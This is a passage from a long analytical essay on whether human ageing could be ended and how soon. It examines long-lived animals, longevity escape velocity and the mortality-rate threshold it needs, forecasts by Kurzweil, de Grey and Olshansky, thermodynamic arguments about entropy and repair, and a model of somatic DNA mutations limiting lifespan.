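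| Greenland shark | Radiocarbon in the eye lenses of 28 females | The largest was about 392, and very probably between 272 and 512 |
| Giant tortoise | Written records of Jonathan, who was fully grown when he reached St Helena in 1882 | Hatched in about 1832 |
| Hydra, a freshwater relative of jellyfish | Deaths among 2,256 animals over eight years | About 0.6% a year, with no rise with age |

The bowhead whale and the Greenland shark show that a vertebrate's body can last for centuries, but not that it can avoid ageing, because nobody has followed enough of these animals to measure how their risk of death changes with age. The shark is a poor model for people, since it lives in near-freezing water and doesn't reach sexual maturity until it is roughly 150 years old. The whale is a better model because it is a warm-blooded mammal with a large brain that keeps working for perhaps two centuries.

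Hydra is the clearest case of an animal that does not age, at least under laboratory conditions. Its death rate of 0.6% a year gives a mean lifespan of about 167 years. That rate is more than eight times the one Bostrom assumes for rejuvenated people, so Hydra counts as ageless because its death rate does not rise with age, not because of how long it lives. Its method would be hard to copy in humans. Hydra is full of stem cells that keep dividing, and it replaces almost its entire body, including its nerve cells, within weeks. Some flatworms go further. In *The Origin of Death*, Wald describes how the planarian pinches itself in two, and then the tail end grows a new head and the head end a new tail. An animal with little to remember can do this without losing much. But most human neurons are post-mitotic (they no longer divide), and a person's memories depend on the connections between them.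 Replacing all of someone's brain cells within weeks might make the brain young but erase those memories.

Some vertebrates, such as tortoises, age very slowly. In a 2022 study of 52 species of turtles and tortoises in zoos and aquariums, Rita da Silva and colleagues found that about three-quarters showed slow or negligible ageing. Among mammals, the naked mole-rat may come closest to negligible ageing. A 2018 analysis of more than 3,000 captive naked mole-rats found no rise in the risk of death with age, though other biologists objected that the data included too few old animals to be sure.

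The oldest example is the germ line, the chain of cells that passes from parents to children through eggs and sperm. Every person alive comes from an unbroken series of dividing cells that goes back more than three billion years. Living matter can therefore maintain itself for as long as it has energy and materials. But the germ line has lasted by discarding its failures. Perhaps half of human conceptions end before birth, many because of genetic faults. A person cannot discard a failing brain and start again from one cell. The germ line has also changed far more than a patient could while remaining the same person. Each child carries about 60 or 70 new mutations, and over billions of years such changes turned microbes into people.

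These examples show that complex animals don't all have to wear out within a century or so, but they leave open whether an adult human could be made equally durable. A bowhead whale has a bowhead's genes in every cell from conception, and they shape its body as it grows. A treatment for ageing has to work on a body that human genes have already built, without stopping the heart or erasing the mind.

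Attempts to extend life by copying traits from long-lived animals have had small effects so far. Naked mole-rats are about the size of mice but live roughly ten times as long. In 2023 Vera Gorbunova, Andrei Seluanov and colleagues at the University of Rochester reported giving mice the mole-rat version of a gene that produces hyaluronan, a substance that seems to protect mole-rats from cancer. The mice had fewer tumours and better health in old age, but their median lifespan rose by only about 4%. Making adult mice live for 20 years would be far stronger evidence for the optimists than the long lifespans of whales.

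### From possible to soon

Feynman's remark and the long-lived animals concern only whether ending ageing is possible. Someone could accept both and still expect it to take five hundred years. Amodei's date depends on how quickly AI makes discoveries, how many rounds of experiments each treatment needs and how long each round lasts. He notes that medicine might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without anyone knowing it by then. Nobody alive has reached 120, so nobody can turn 150 before the end of 2056.

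Sickle cell disease shows how long a cure can take to arrive after it becomes possible in principle. By 1957 the biochemist Vernon Ingram had traced the disease to a single change in one protein, and from then on a cure was plainly possible in principle. Doctors first treated a sickle cell patient with CRISPR in 2019, and British regulators approved the therapy in 2023. If AI had made the first 62 years of that work go ten times as fast but left the four years of trials and approval unchanged, the whole process would still have taken about ten years. It would have taken that long even though the disease has one known cause and doctors can take the blood-forming cells out of the body, edit them and put them back.

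## Longevity escape velocity and the rate of progress it needs

A complete treatment for ageing could take many decades, but people alive today might not have to wait for it. De Grey (2004) argued in *Escape Velocity* that early treatments would only need to keep patients alive until better ones arrived. He estimated that a 30% increase in healthy lifespan would give the first users another 20 years. Scientists could use those years to develop treatments that added another 30%, and then do the same again. Patients would never need a perfect treatment as long as treatments improved faster than damage built up in their bodies.

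De Grey called the necessary rate of progress "actuarial escape velocity" and compared ageing to jumping off a cliff with jet propulsion. Ageing acts like gravity, shortening the time a person has left, and better medicine acts like thrust. Weak thrust only delays the impact, but strong thrust that starts early enough carries the jumper away from the ground. People who were already frail when the first treatments arrived would live perhaps 20 or 30 years longer than their parents, while people only a little younger might never become frail. De Grey concluded that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

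Medicine already keeps some people alive long enough to benefit from later advances. In *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, Steele (2026) imagines a child of the 1950s who escapes polio because of a new vaccine, avoids a heart attack in the 2000s because of statins, and lives long enough to receive a cancer treatment from the 2020s. Escape velocity would require such advances to come much faster and to continue indefinitely. De Grey assumed that they would, but did not show it.

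Longevity escape velocity would also require some treatment for every serious kind of damage. De Grey told Friend in 2025 that people would still die, "probably right on schedule", if medicine delayed changes in 90% of the pathways of ageing. Repairing half of every kind of damage could therefore delay death, but repairing nine of ten kinds perfectly might not, because the tenth would still kill people at about the usual age.

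### Why life expectancy at birth is the wrong measure

Escape velocity concerns the remaining life expectancy of people who are already alive. Journalists often describe it as life expectancy rising by more than a year per year, which is misleading if it means life expectancy at birth. If doctors took a decade to learn how to save the three in ten children who die in the earlier example, life expectancy at birth would rise by 1.8 years per calendar year, but no adult would live longer.

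In the American figures from 24 Канал, a man's remaining life expectancy falls by only 0.75 years between ages 60 and 61. Medicine would keep it steady if, in that year, it raised the life expectancy of 61-year-olds by 0.75 years. "A year gained for each year lived" is therefore an approximation, and the exact condition is easier to state using the hazard rate.

### The threshold

Under the Gompertz law, the hazard grows with age at a rate *b* of about 0.087 a year, which is ln 2 divided by eight years. Suppose that medicine also lowers the hazard at every age at a rate *r*. A person whose hazard is *h* today will then have this hazard after *t* years:

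*h* × e^((*b* − *r*)*t*)

The person's hazard still rises, but more slowly, if *r* is smaller than *b*, stays the same if the two are equal, and falls if *r* is larger. A continuous rate of 0.087 corresponds to a fall of 8.3% from one year to the next, so escape velocity means cutting death rates at every age by at least 8.3% a year. De Grey's figure was about 10%, because he used the ages at which most people die, where the hazard climbs slightly faster. After 40 years at 8.3%, a 100-year-old would have the same risk of dying as a 60-year-old has now. Progress could also come in bursts, and a tenfold cut in death rates every 27 years would have the same average effect, although more people would die waiting for the next one.

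The table applies this to a 60-year-old American man with a hazard of 1.16% a year. It assumes that 0.07 percentage points of that is fixed background mortality and that medicine can reduce the rest.

| Yearly fall in the ageing part of the hazard | His hazard at 100 | Age by which half of such men have died |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 81 |
| 1.4% | 20% | 84 |
| 7% | 2.0% | 104 |
| 8.3% | 1.2% | 120 |
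| 9% | 0.9% | 138 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 245 |

At 7%, just below the threshold, the ageing part of his hazard doubles every 49 years instead of every eight. He gains more than two decades but continues to age. At 9%, just above the threshold, the ageing part halves every 90 years. Background mortality puts a floor under the total hazard in every case. For the men in the bottom row, the hazard levels off at 0.07% a year, so all of them die eventually, whereas more than half would never die if there were no background mortality.

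The formula also shows how much a person's chances would depend on their age when such progress began. If the ageing part of the hazard fell by 10% a year and there were no other causes of death, about 90% of 40-year-old men would never die of ageing, compared with 56% of 60-year-olds and 4% of 80-year-olds.

### How fast death rates are falling

Even in rich countries, death rates among old people are falling at only about one-sixth of the speed needed for longevity escape velocity. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions in 13 Western European countries, home to about 400 million people. Between 2010 and 2019, the chance of dying between the ages of 75 and 84 fell by about 1.4% a year. The chance of dying between the ages of 55 and 74 fell by 1.2% a year for men and 0.7% for women.

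Dividing *r* by *b* converts these rates into time. A fall of 1.4% a year adds about 0.16 years, or two months, to life expectancy each calendar year. This agrees with Steele's figure of "a couple of months" for the present gain, and with the regional averages for the 2010s of 65 days a year for men and 40 for women.

The worldwide figures for old people are lower still. *Epidemiological and demographic trends and projections in global health*, an analysis for a Lancet commission, reports that the death rate at 70 and over fell by 32% between 1970 and 2019, or about 0.8% a year. Over the same period, the death rate of children under 15 fell by nearly 80%, or about 3.2% a year, which was one of the great successes of modern public health. Escape velocity would require more than twice that 3.2% rate at every age, including ages at which a patient has several diseases that could each be fatal.

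### What Olshansky and colleagues found

Olshansky and colleagues tested a much weaker claim than escape velocity in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (*Nature Aging*, October 2024). According to ZME Science, they defined radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy at birth of at least 0.3 years per calendar year. By the arithmetic above, death rates would have to fall by about 2.6% a year to achieve that, less than a third of the rate needed for escape velocity.

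Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024) lists the eight long-lived countries in the study as Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Life expectancy rose more slowly in the latest decade in all eight, and in Hong Kong and the United States. According to ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says*, the average gain fell from about two and a half years per decade in 1990 to one and a half in the 2010s, when the United States gained almost nothing.

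At 2019 death rates, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born in these places would reach 100, according to Live Science's *Life expectancy is increasing at a slower rate this century*. Hong Kong has the highest shares, at 12.8% and 4.4%. Olshansky expects the shares to stay below 15% for women and 5% for men in most countries, according to Manila Bulletin's *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* (2024). A life expectancy of 110 would require more than 70% of women to reach 100.

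The figure of 5.1% assumes that death rates never improve again. If they fell by 1.4% a year at every age for the next century, about 42% of those girls would reach 100. That assumption is generous, since death rates above 90 have fallen more slowly, but the difference between the two results helps to explain why forecasters could disagree so widely. Scimex's *Our lifespans aren't getting much longer* reports that some forecasts from the 1990s had most children born this century living to 100. Olshansky's limit of 15% is also a forecast, and it depends on progress slowing further.

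He thinks progress is slowing because "aging gets in the way", but the regional data point partly to another cause. If people were approaching a biological ceiling, gains in life expectancy should slow first where people live longest. Bonnet and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In the region with the highest male life expectancy each year, the annual gain rose from 64 days in the 1990s to 96 in the 2010s. For women, the equivalent gain slipped from 56 days to 48. In the bottom tenth of regions, the gain for men dropped from 129 days to 59. *Benchmarking progress in non-communicable diseases* similarly found that countries where deaths from chronic disease fell only slightly after 2010 were not the ones where such deaths were already rare.

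Much of the slowdown therefore looks like a failure to bring other regions up to the health of the best ones. This weakens the case for a ceiling close to present life expectancy, but it gives little reason to expect escape velocity, because even a gain of 96 days a year is only about a quarter of the pace required.

### Could the trend break?

These trends were all recorded without superintelligence or drugs proven to slow human ageing. *Fight Aging!'s Progress Isn't Fast Enough*, a blog post supporting rejuvenation research, replies to Olshansky that the old approach treated the diseases of ageing but not its causes, so its modest results are a poor guide to treatments aimed at the causes. Olshansky allows for this by making an exception for medicine that markedly slows ageing.

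Death rates can change direction suddenly when a treatment acts on the cause of a disease. The American death rate from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997, after doctors began using combinations of antiviral drugs. Nobody could have predicted that fall by extending the trend of the early 1990s. But this was one fall in deaths from one virus, whereas escape velocity would require indefinitely halving deaths from all the diseases of ageing about every eight years.

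Dario Amodei's tenfold speed-up would in theory be enough to reach longevity escape velocity, because it would cut death rates among old people by about 13% a year. But a century of progress at the recent pace would add only about 16 years of life. If AI compressed that century into a decade, people would gain 16 years while growing ten years older, and their remaining life expectancy would start to fall again as soon as the speed-up ended. The calculation also assumes that ten times as many discoveries would make death rates fall ten times as fast, which nobody has shown.

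A break caused by slower ageing should be visible in the statistics, because ages at death would tend to spread out if some people's hazard began to double more slowly. In *Slowdown in mortality improvements and trends in lifespan inequality across high-income countries*, Zheng, van Raalte and Sasson (2026) found that the spread narrowed slightly between 2010 and 2019 in 18 of 20 countries, all except Canada and the United States. The spread usually narrows when medicine prevents early deaths. These data predate today's AI, so they can't show what AI will do, but they contain no sign that a break had already begun.

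Everlife Capital's investor newsletter, *Longevity Escape Velocity*, reports that Matt Kaeberlein, who has studied the biology of ageing for more than 20 years, says no data support the idea that escape velocity is getting closer and calls believing it without data "faith". Gefen notes that most attempts to treat ageing are still in cell studies, animal trials or preliminary research in people. Kurzweil's date of 2032 would require such work to make death rates fall about six times as fast within six years, at least among the "most diligent" people he has in mind.

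Even then, it would be hard to tell whether he was right. Proving that a treatment adds 20 years of life could take decades, as 24 Канал points out, because researchers would have to compare deaths from all causes among treated people and similar untreated people. A large trial in old people could detect a lower death rate much sooner. But escape velocity also depends on future treatments arriving on time, which no trial can test in advance.

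Official projections assume no break in the trend. According to the OECD's *Life expectancy*, the average 65-year-old woman in its member countries has 21.6 years left, and the projection for 2065 is 25.3. For men, the figure rises from 18.5 to 22.7. Both gains average about five weeks per calendar year. These projections mostly continue past trends, so they are weak evidence against a break, but they show what pension planners are preparing for.

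### How earlier predictions have fared

Kurzweil said in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40, but Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) points out that it could not. At a talk in 2024 he predicted escape velocity for 2029, and he now predicts it for 2032. An older forecast, that ageing would be "dramatically slowed" by 2029, still has about three years left.

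De Grey was more careful in 2004. He wrote that effective human treatments were probably at least 25 years away and could take 100, so that forecast has not failed. He was bolder about mice, predicting that with perhaps $100 million a year, scientists would very probably be able, within ten years, to treble the remaining lifespan of mice that had already lived two-thirds of a normal life. For a mouse that would otherwise live three years, that means two extra years. He did not get funding on that scale, and nobody had produced such mice by 2014. Everlife Capital reports that his foundation began testing treatments on 1,000 mice in 2023 and gained four months, against a new goal of twelve. The newsletter also says that for more than a decade he has given even odds of human escape velocity within 12 to 15 years, which means his predicted date has kept moving back.

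The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis said in 2024 that healthy people with enough money would have access to escape velocity by the end of 2030. The following year he sounded less certain, telling Friend, "We don't really understand the biology of aging yet." He added that he would consider it a failure if everyone had not gained 20 to 30 healthy years within the next 25. That gain would roughly amount to escape velocity, but much later than 2030.

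Pessimists have made bad forecasts too. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that average life expectancy could never rise above 64.75 years, unaware that women in New Zealand had already passed that figure. Olshansky and his colleagues forecast more accurately in 1990 that medical advances would add less and less to life expectancy, and the gains slowed over the next three decades. He told KVIA in 2024 that many people had disagreed with the forecast because they expected new technology to accelerate the gains.

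## Does the second law of thermodynamics make ageing inevitable?

Some sceptics think physics already shows that ageing can never be ended. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, explained his doubts about radical life extension in *Radical Life-Extension Is Not around the Corner* (Scientific American, 2016). He began with the second law of thermodynamics, because of which "entropy will get us in the long run, if not the short". He also quoted the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1928 that he could offer no hope to any theory that went against this law. If the law does make ageing inevitable, a superintelligence could not end it, because it could not change a law of physics.

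### The argument from entropy

According to the second law, the entropy of an isolated system never falls. A system is isolated if neither energy nor matter crosses its boundary, and its entropy is

*S* = *k* ln *W*

where *W* is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit the system's state and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The law holds because disordered arrangements vastly outnumber ordered ones. If ten gas molecules move at random around a box, all ten will be in the left half about one time in 1,000. With 100 molecules, the chance is about one in 10³⁰. Strictly speaking, then, entropy "almost never" falls in an isolated system, as von Hegner (2012) puts it in *The improbable event of spontaneous cell rejuvenation*, but a human cell contains so many molecules that the exceptions make no practical difference.

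Shermer goes straight from this law to the death of the body. Leonard Hayflick (2007), in *Entropy Explains Aging, Genetic Determinism Explains Longevity*, filled in the steps. Hayflick was the American biologist who discovered that normal human cells stop dividing after a limited number of divisions. His argument has four premises:

1. Concentrated energy disperses unless something hinders it, in open systems as well as closed ones.
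2. The body's molecules work only while chemical bonds hold them in the right structure, and dispersing energy breaks those structures.
3. Cells repair or replace damaged molecules, but the molecules that do the repairing suffer the same damage.
4. Natural selection favoured bodies whose repair kept up until they had reproduced, and had no reason to keep it going indefinitely.

He concludes that damage eventually outruns repair in every animal that reaches a fixed size at maturity. But this conclusion depends on the premise about natural selection, which concerns what evolution happened to produce. Without that premise, the argument would need another reason why repair has to fall behind.

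Hayflick also compares bodies with cars, which wear out without instructions to do so. In a reply for the Society of Actuaries, Bakos objected that Hayflick had not taken the comparison far enough. Collectors keep hundred-year-old cars running by replacing parts as they fail, and the second law applies to those cars too.

### Why a body can stay ordered

In *What is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked how living things avoid decay for so long. He answered that they take in food, which has low entropy for the energy it contains, and give off heat and waste, which carry more entropy away. "What an organism feeds upon is negative entropy," he wrote. In a later note he admitted that for physicists he would have written about free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. He also stressed that giving off heat is essential to life because it removes the entropy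 that a body unavoidably produces.

When heat leaves a body, it takes with it an amount of entropy equal to the heat divided by the temperature. If we ignore the smaller amounts that food, air and waste carry, the entropy of a body changes at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = σ − *Q*/*T*

where σ is the entropy produced inside the body each second, *Q* is the heat it gives off each second and *T* is its temperature. The second law requires only that σ is never negative. The body's own entropy can stay constant, or even fall, as long as enough heat leaves. A freezer works in the same way when it turns water into ice, which has lower entropy, while warming the kitchen.

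Hayflick is right that the law applies to open systems, since nothing that happens inside a body can destroy entropy. But that doesn't mean entropy has to build up there. The law applies equally to a child of eight and a man of 80, although the man is hundreds of times more likely to die within a year. Hayflick accepts that the same molecular damage occurs in young people and that their repair keeps pace with it. The balance between damage and repair changes with age, and the second law doesn't determine it.

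### How much entropy a person produces

An adult who eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day gives off about 100 watts of heat at a body temperature of about 310 kelvin (37°C), so about 0.32 joules per kelvin of entropy leave the body each second (100 ÷ 310). *A novel method for estimating the entropy generation rate* gives a similar figure for the entropy produced at rest, 0.21 joules per kelvin each second, and a higher one, 2.19, during exercise. If a 70-kilogram person could not lose any heat, their body would warm by about 1.5°C an hour and they would die within hours.

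Silva and Annamalai (2008), in *Entropy Generation and Human Aging*, calculated that an average American produces 11,404 kilojoules per kelvin of entropy for every kilogram of body mass over a lifetime. They estimated how much food energy people need at each age, subtracted the part that cells capture in ATP (the molecule that powers most of their work) and divided the remaining heat by body temperature. By a much cruder calculation, a 70-kilogram person with a body temperature of 310 kelvin who gives off 100 watts of heat for 80 years produces nearly the same amount per kilogram, about 11,600 kilojoules per kelvin.

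This figure measures the entropy a person produces, nearly all of which leaves the body. A kilogram of water at body temperature contains only about 4 kilojoules per kelvin of entropy, and people are mostly water, so nobody could be storing an extra 11,404. Silva and Annamalai themselves write that the entropy is "constantly flushed out" throughout life.

Some later accounts have misreported the result. Popovic (2018), in *Thermodynamic Mechanism of Life and Aging*, gives it as 11.404 instead of 11,404 and describes it as an increase in the organism's own entropy. The comma in the original marks thousands, which is consistent with the separate totals of 11,508 for men and 11,299 for women. A person produces 11.404 kilojoules per kelvin per kilogram in about four weeks.

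Silva and Annamalai treat 11,404 as a limit at which people die. Their model predicts lifespans of 73.78 years for men and 81.61 for women, close to the actual American averages of 74.63 and 80.36, but they calculated the limit from those averages, so the match does not test the theory. Its other predictions are poor. A beagle would have to live for 43 years to produce as much entropy per kilogram as a person, but beagles live for about 13.5. Very active men would die at 53 and sedentary men at 85, although exercise usually lowers the risk of death. Silva and Annamalai acknowledge this conflict with medical advice and suggest that moderate exercise may be best. Entropy production per kilogram is also only a third as high at 75 as at the age of one, while the risk of death is far higher.

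### The minimum cost of repair

A body might be able to export entropy and still not have enough energy to repair itself completely. Part of repair is restoring information, and physics sets a minimum energy for doing so. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that resetting one bit of memory must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. The reset reduces the bit's possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. At body temperature, the minimum heat released is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

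DNA gives a sense of scale. Most human cells with a nucleus hold about 6 billion pairs of DNA letters. Each pair can take four forms, which makes two bits per pair and 12 billion bits per cell. The body has about 30 trillion cells, so resetting every bit in all of them would cost at least

12 billion × 30 trillion × 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 1,100 joules

A person gives off that much heat in about eleven seconds.

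This calculation illustrates a lower bound, and real repair would take far more energy. It counts too much DNA, because most of the 30 trillion cells are red blood cells, which have none, but it leaves out nearly all the work of repair. Cells use roughly 50 molecules of ATP to make a single DNA letter from scratch. At that rate, rebuilding the same quantity of DNA would take about 1.5 million joules, which is as much heat as the body gives off in four hours. Repair would also involve finding the damage and fixing proteins, membranes and the structure of whole tissues.

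Even so, the energy needed for repair is unlikely to prevent people from ending ageing. An adult already breaks down and rebuilds roughly 300 grams of protein a day on an ordinary diet, and a treatment could spread its repairs over months or years.

### When the repair machinery decays too

Peter Hoffmann, a physicist at Wayne State University, made a better argument from physics in a 2016 essay for Nautilus. Water molecules strike the proteins in a cell about a trillion times a second. Proteins use some of this random motion to do their work, but over time it also damages them, as do reactive by-products of metabolism. Cells repair most of the damage, and stem cells usually replace any cell that is beyond repair. Some damage still builds up, and it weakens the repair systems. For example, when the mitochondria that supply a cell's energy begin to fail, the cell has less energy to repair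 its DNA. Hoffmann thinks this feedback explains why the hazard rate rises exponentially with age.

Extra energy does not help a cell that has lost the instructions for repair. Schrödinger compared the growth of disorder to a library where nobody puts the books back. Reshelving a book takes little energy, but the librarian has to know where it belongs. Hoffmann points out that a cell can repair DNA only if it has an intact copy to work from.

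Hoffmann's evidence that thermal damage causes ageing is weaker. He cites a Harvard Medical School experiment in which roundworms lived longer at lower temperatures. Their survival curve stretched without changing shape, and the amount of stretching followed the formula for how fast heat breaks chemical bonds. But temperature affects the speed of almost every reaction in a worm, including repair. In 2013 Shawn Xu and colleagues at the University of Michigan also reported that cold extended worms' lives less when they lacked the gene for a particular cold-sensing protein.

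Hoffmann also pulled pairs of proteins apart in his laboratory and found that their bonds survived increasing force in the same pattern as people survive increasing age. But the bonds became more likely to break because he pulled harder, whereas people become more likely to die because their bodies change, so the fact that one formula describes both curves doesn't show that they have the same cause.

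Thermal motion also cannot explain why mammals age at such different speeds. Mice, humans and bowhead whales have similar body temperatures, but a mouse lives for about three years and a bowhead may live for two centuries. Hayflick accepts that genes govern how long an animal lives, through the quality of its molecules and how well it repairs them. He uses entropy only to explain why its body eventually fails.

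Whether decaying repair machinery leads to collapse depends on how strong the repair is to begin with. Suppose that a tissue gains one unit of damage a day and that its repair machinery, when intact, removes 10% of the existing damage each day. Suppose also that each unit of damage weakens the machinery, lowering that share by 0.16 percentage points. If *D* is the amount of damage, its daily change is

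1 − (0.10 − 0.0016*D*) × *D*

At 12.5 units of damage, the weakened machinery removes 8% a day, which equals the one unit that arrives, so the damage stops growing. If an illness pushes it up to 40 units, it gradually returns to 12.5. Above 50 units, the machinery is too weak to keep up and the damage grows without limit. If new damage arrived at 1.6 units a day instead of one, there would be no stable level and the tissue would always fail. These numbers are invented, but they show that repair machinery can be constantly damaged and still keep a tissue stable indefinitely.

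Max Unfried, who studies the physics of ageing at the National University of Singapore, describes ageing in a similar way. In Nautilus' *Could Physics Help Us Solve the Mystery of Aging?* (2026), he compares daily changes in blood pressure and glucose to marbles rolling around in a bowl. Ageing flattens the bowl until a marble rolls out. He thinks drugs that steady the marbles might add as many as 15 healthy years, but that raising the maximum lifespan would require restoring the bowl. In the example above, the depth of the bowl corresponds to the gap between 12.5 and 50 units, which narrows as damage arrives faster or repair weakens.

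Bodies also do not repair some kinds of damage at all. For example, cells never replace the proteins at the centre of the eye's lens, so changes to those proteins accumulate throughout life. Fixing such damage would require a new repair process or a replacement part, because strengthening existing repair would not help.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Early computers posed a similar problem because they contained thousands of vacuum tubes that often failed. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a reliable machine could be built entirely from unreliable parts, including the parts that correct errors.

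Without correction, errors destroy whatever a machine stores. If a memory component has a 0.5% chance of error at each step, its content after 1,000 steps is no more reliable than a coin toss. Von Neumann's basic remedy was to run three copies of a machine and accept the majority result. The part that counts the votes can also fail. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the vote counter fails with probability ε, the chance of a wrong result is

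ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If ε is less than one in six, repeated voting can hold the error rate steady indefinitely. With vote counters that fail 8% of the time, for instance, the error rate settles at about 11%. If ε is one in six or more, the errors accumulate until the output is worthless.

Tripling the machine at every step soon requires an impossible number of parts, so von Neumann also designed a more practical system. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and added components that regularly restored the signal to what most of the wires were carrying. This works only if the individual parts fail less than 1.07% of the time. For parts that fail 0.5% of the time, his formula gives these results:

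| Wires in each bundle | Chance of a malfunction per operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3% |
| 5,000 | about 1 in 160,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3 billion |
| 20,000 | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |

Doubling the bundle from 10,000 wires to 20,000 makes malfunctions about 300 million times rarer. Von Neumann applied this to a system the size of the human nervous system, with 10 trillion parts each acting ten times a second. Bundles of about 28,000 wires would let it run for 10,000 years between serious errors, although he doubted that real brains follow such a rigid design.

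Von Neumann's result disproves the general claim that repair must eventually fail because the repairers are as fragile as everything else. Applying it to a body is harder, because the proof depends on conditions that bodies often don't meet. The errors have to be independent, but inflammation or a weak heart harms many organs at once. The error rate also has to stay constant, an assumption he called unrealistic. If ageing raised the rate from 0.5% to 1.1%, even the largest bundle would not make the system reliable. A cancer cell also multiplies, unlike a bad wire in his machine, which affects only its own signal.

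Von Neumann also had to assume that the pattern of connections never failed. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, removed that assumption. He designed a row of simple, identical machines whose error-correction system is also exposed to errors and repairs itself. But a machine that makes a mistake in his design works normally at the next step, whereas a dead neuron stays dead. Gács noted that permanent failures might matter more in practice and that researchers had studied them less thoroughly.

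A body would therefore need to replace failed parts before there were too many for the working parts to override. It already replaces cells in the blood, skin and gut lining, but hardly any brain neurons.

Gács also states that a system with a fixed number of unreliable parts cannot preserve even one bit of information forever, whatever its design. The longest time it can keep the bit grows exponentially with the number of parts, so it can be immense.

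### What the law rules out for a body

The second law does rule out staying alive in isolation from the surroundings. Everyone needs a continuing supply of free energy and somewhere to send waste heat, so the fate of the universe ultimately limits how long anyone can live. Repair will always consume energy, and it must continue throughout life because thermal motion keeps causing new damage in any warm body.

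The second law does not prevent a body from repairing damage as fast as it appears, or from reversing existing damage. Hydra obeys the same physics as humans, and its death rate does not rise with age. senescence.info's *Is Aging Genetic or Is It Wear and Tear?* goes too far in declaring the second law "not applicable to aging". The law applies to ageing as it does to everything else, but it doesn't set the speed of ageing or require the death rate to rise with age. Von Hegner calls the connection between entropy and ageing "too general to be of any consequence in applied science".

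After readers objected that bodies are open systems, Hoffmann conceded much of this in his reply, Nautilus' *Physics Makes Aging Inevitable* (2016). He accepted that people could in principle improve the body's repair systems, though the complexity meant that this would take "many, many years". He added that humans will always be "subject to the game of probabilities" and will lose in the end. This is a good reason to expect everyone to die eventually, but it doesn't show that the risk of death must rise with age.

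Shermer's phrase "in the long run" has the same weakness, because it fits a lifespan of 80 years as well as one of 80,000. His claim that radical life extension is not imminent must depend on his other objections, that technological trends may not continue and that ageing has no single cause.

Unfried is more cautious about what physics can prove. Asked whether ageing was inevitable in the way that falling objects obey gravity, he replied, "Inevitable is a hard word." He thinks the limit for humans with their "existing blueprints" is probably around 120 years, since physical models of ageing collapse at about 120 to 150. He also says that nobody can currently treat the random damage caused by thermal motion, and he expects medicine based on thermodynamics to take another 50 to 100 years. These are serious obstacles to ending ageing soon, but they come from the body's present design and the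 present state of medicine, and the second law does not prevent either from changing.

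## Lost information: how far DNA damage would limit a body that is otherwise repaired

Repair needs correct instructions as well as energy, and a cell's basic instructions are in its DNA. A somatic mutation is a change in a body cell's DNA that arises during life rather than being inherited. Cells fix most DNA damage soon after it happens, using the intact strand as a guide. But once both strands carry the same wrong letter, the cell cannot detect the error. In 1959 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that people age because such errors build up. If he was even partly right, people would go on ageing after medicine had repaired everything else.

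Efimov and colleagues calculated how long people would live if medicine removed every cause of ageing except somatic mutations, and all other risks stayed at the level of a Swiss 30-year-old. With those risks alone, half of people would survive for 1,759 years. Mutations reduce that to about 156 years. The title of their paper calls the result an "entropic upper bound on human lifespan", which is stronger than the calculation supports.

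### How mutations would wear down the brain

In the model, a neuron dies when a mutation disables a gene it cannot live without, and no new neuron replaces it. If the same fraction μ of the surviving neurons dies each year, the number left after *t* years is

*X*(*t*) = *K* e^(−μ*t*)

where *K* is the number at the start.

To estimate μ, Efimov and colleagues used DNA sequences that other researchers had obtained from about 65 single neurons from healthy donors of different ages. On average, a neuron gained 17.5 single-letter changes and 6.9 small insertions or deletions a year. They then estimated how likely each observed mutation was to kill its cell, based on whether it lay in or near an essential gene, how badly it would damage that gene, and whether losing one of the cell's two copies would be enough to cause harm. They identified essential genes mostly from experiments that disabled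 genes in mice. They estimated that about one in 8,100 single-letter changes is lethal, as is one in 26,000 insertions or deletions. Multiplying the yearly number of each type of mutation by its chance of being lethal, then adding the results, gives μ = 0.00244, which means that 0.244% of neurons die each year.

In the model, the brain fails when it has 60% of the average number of neurons. No study has measured such a cut-off. Efimov and colleagues chose 60% because people with Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions usually have clear symptoms once they have lost 30–50% of the neurons in the affected parts of the cortex. The cut-off therefore marks the loss of independent living rather than death, which some people have avoided even after the removal of half their cortex.

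At a loss of 0.244% a year, an average brain would be down to 60% of its original neurons after ln(1/0.6) ÷ 0.00244, or 209 years. The published median is slightly lower, at 198 years, because the model lets brain size and mutation rate vary between people. By then, an average brain would have lost 38% of its neurons. If brains failed after losing 30% of their neurons instead of 40%, the same formula would give 146 years, and if they failed after losing 50%, it would give 284.

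### Why the liver would last so much longer

The model gives very different results for organs that replace their cells:

| Cells | Lost to mutations per year | Share left when the organ fails | Median time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.244% | 60% | 198 years |
| Heart muscle cells | 0.261% | 55% | 212 years |
| Airway basal cells, which renew the lining of the lungs | 0.208% | 23% | 4,423 years |
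| Liver cells | 0.124% | 20% | 37,664 years |

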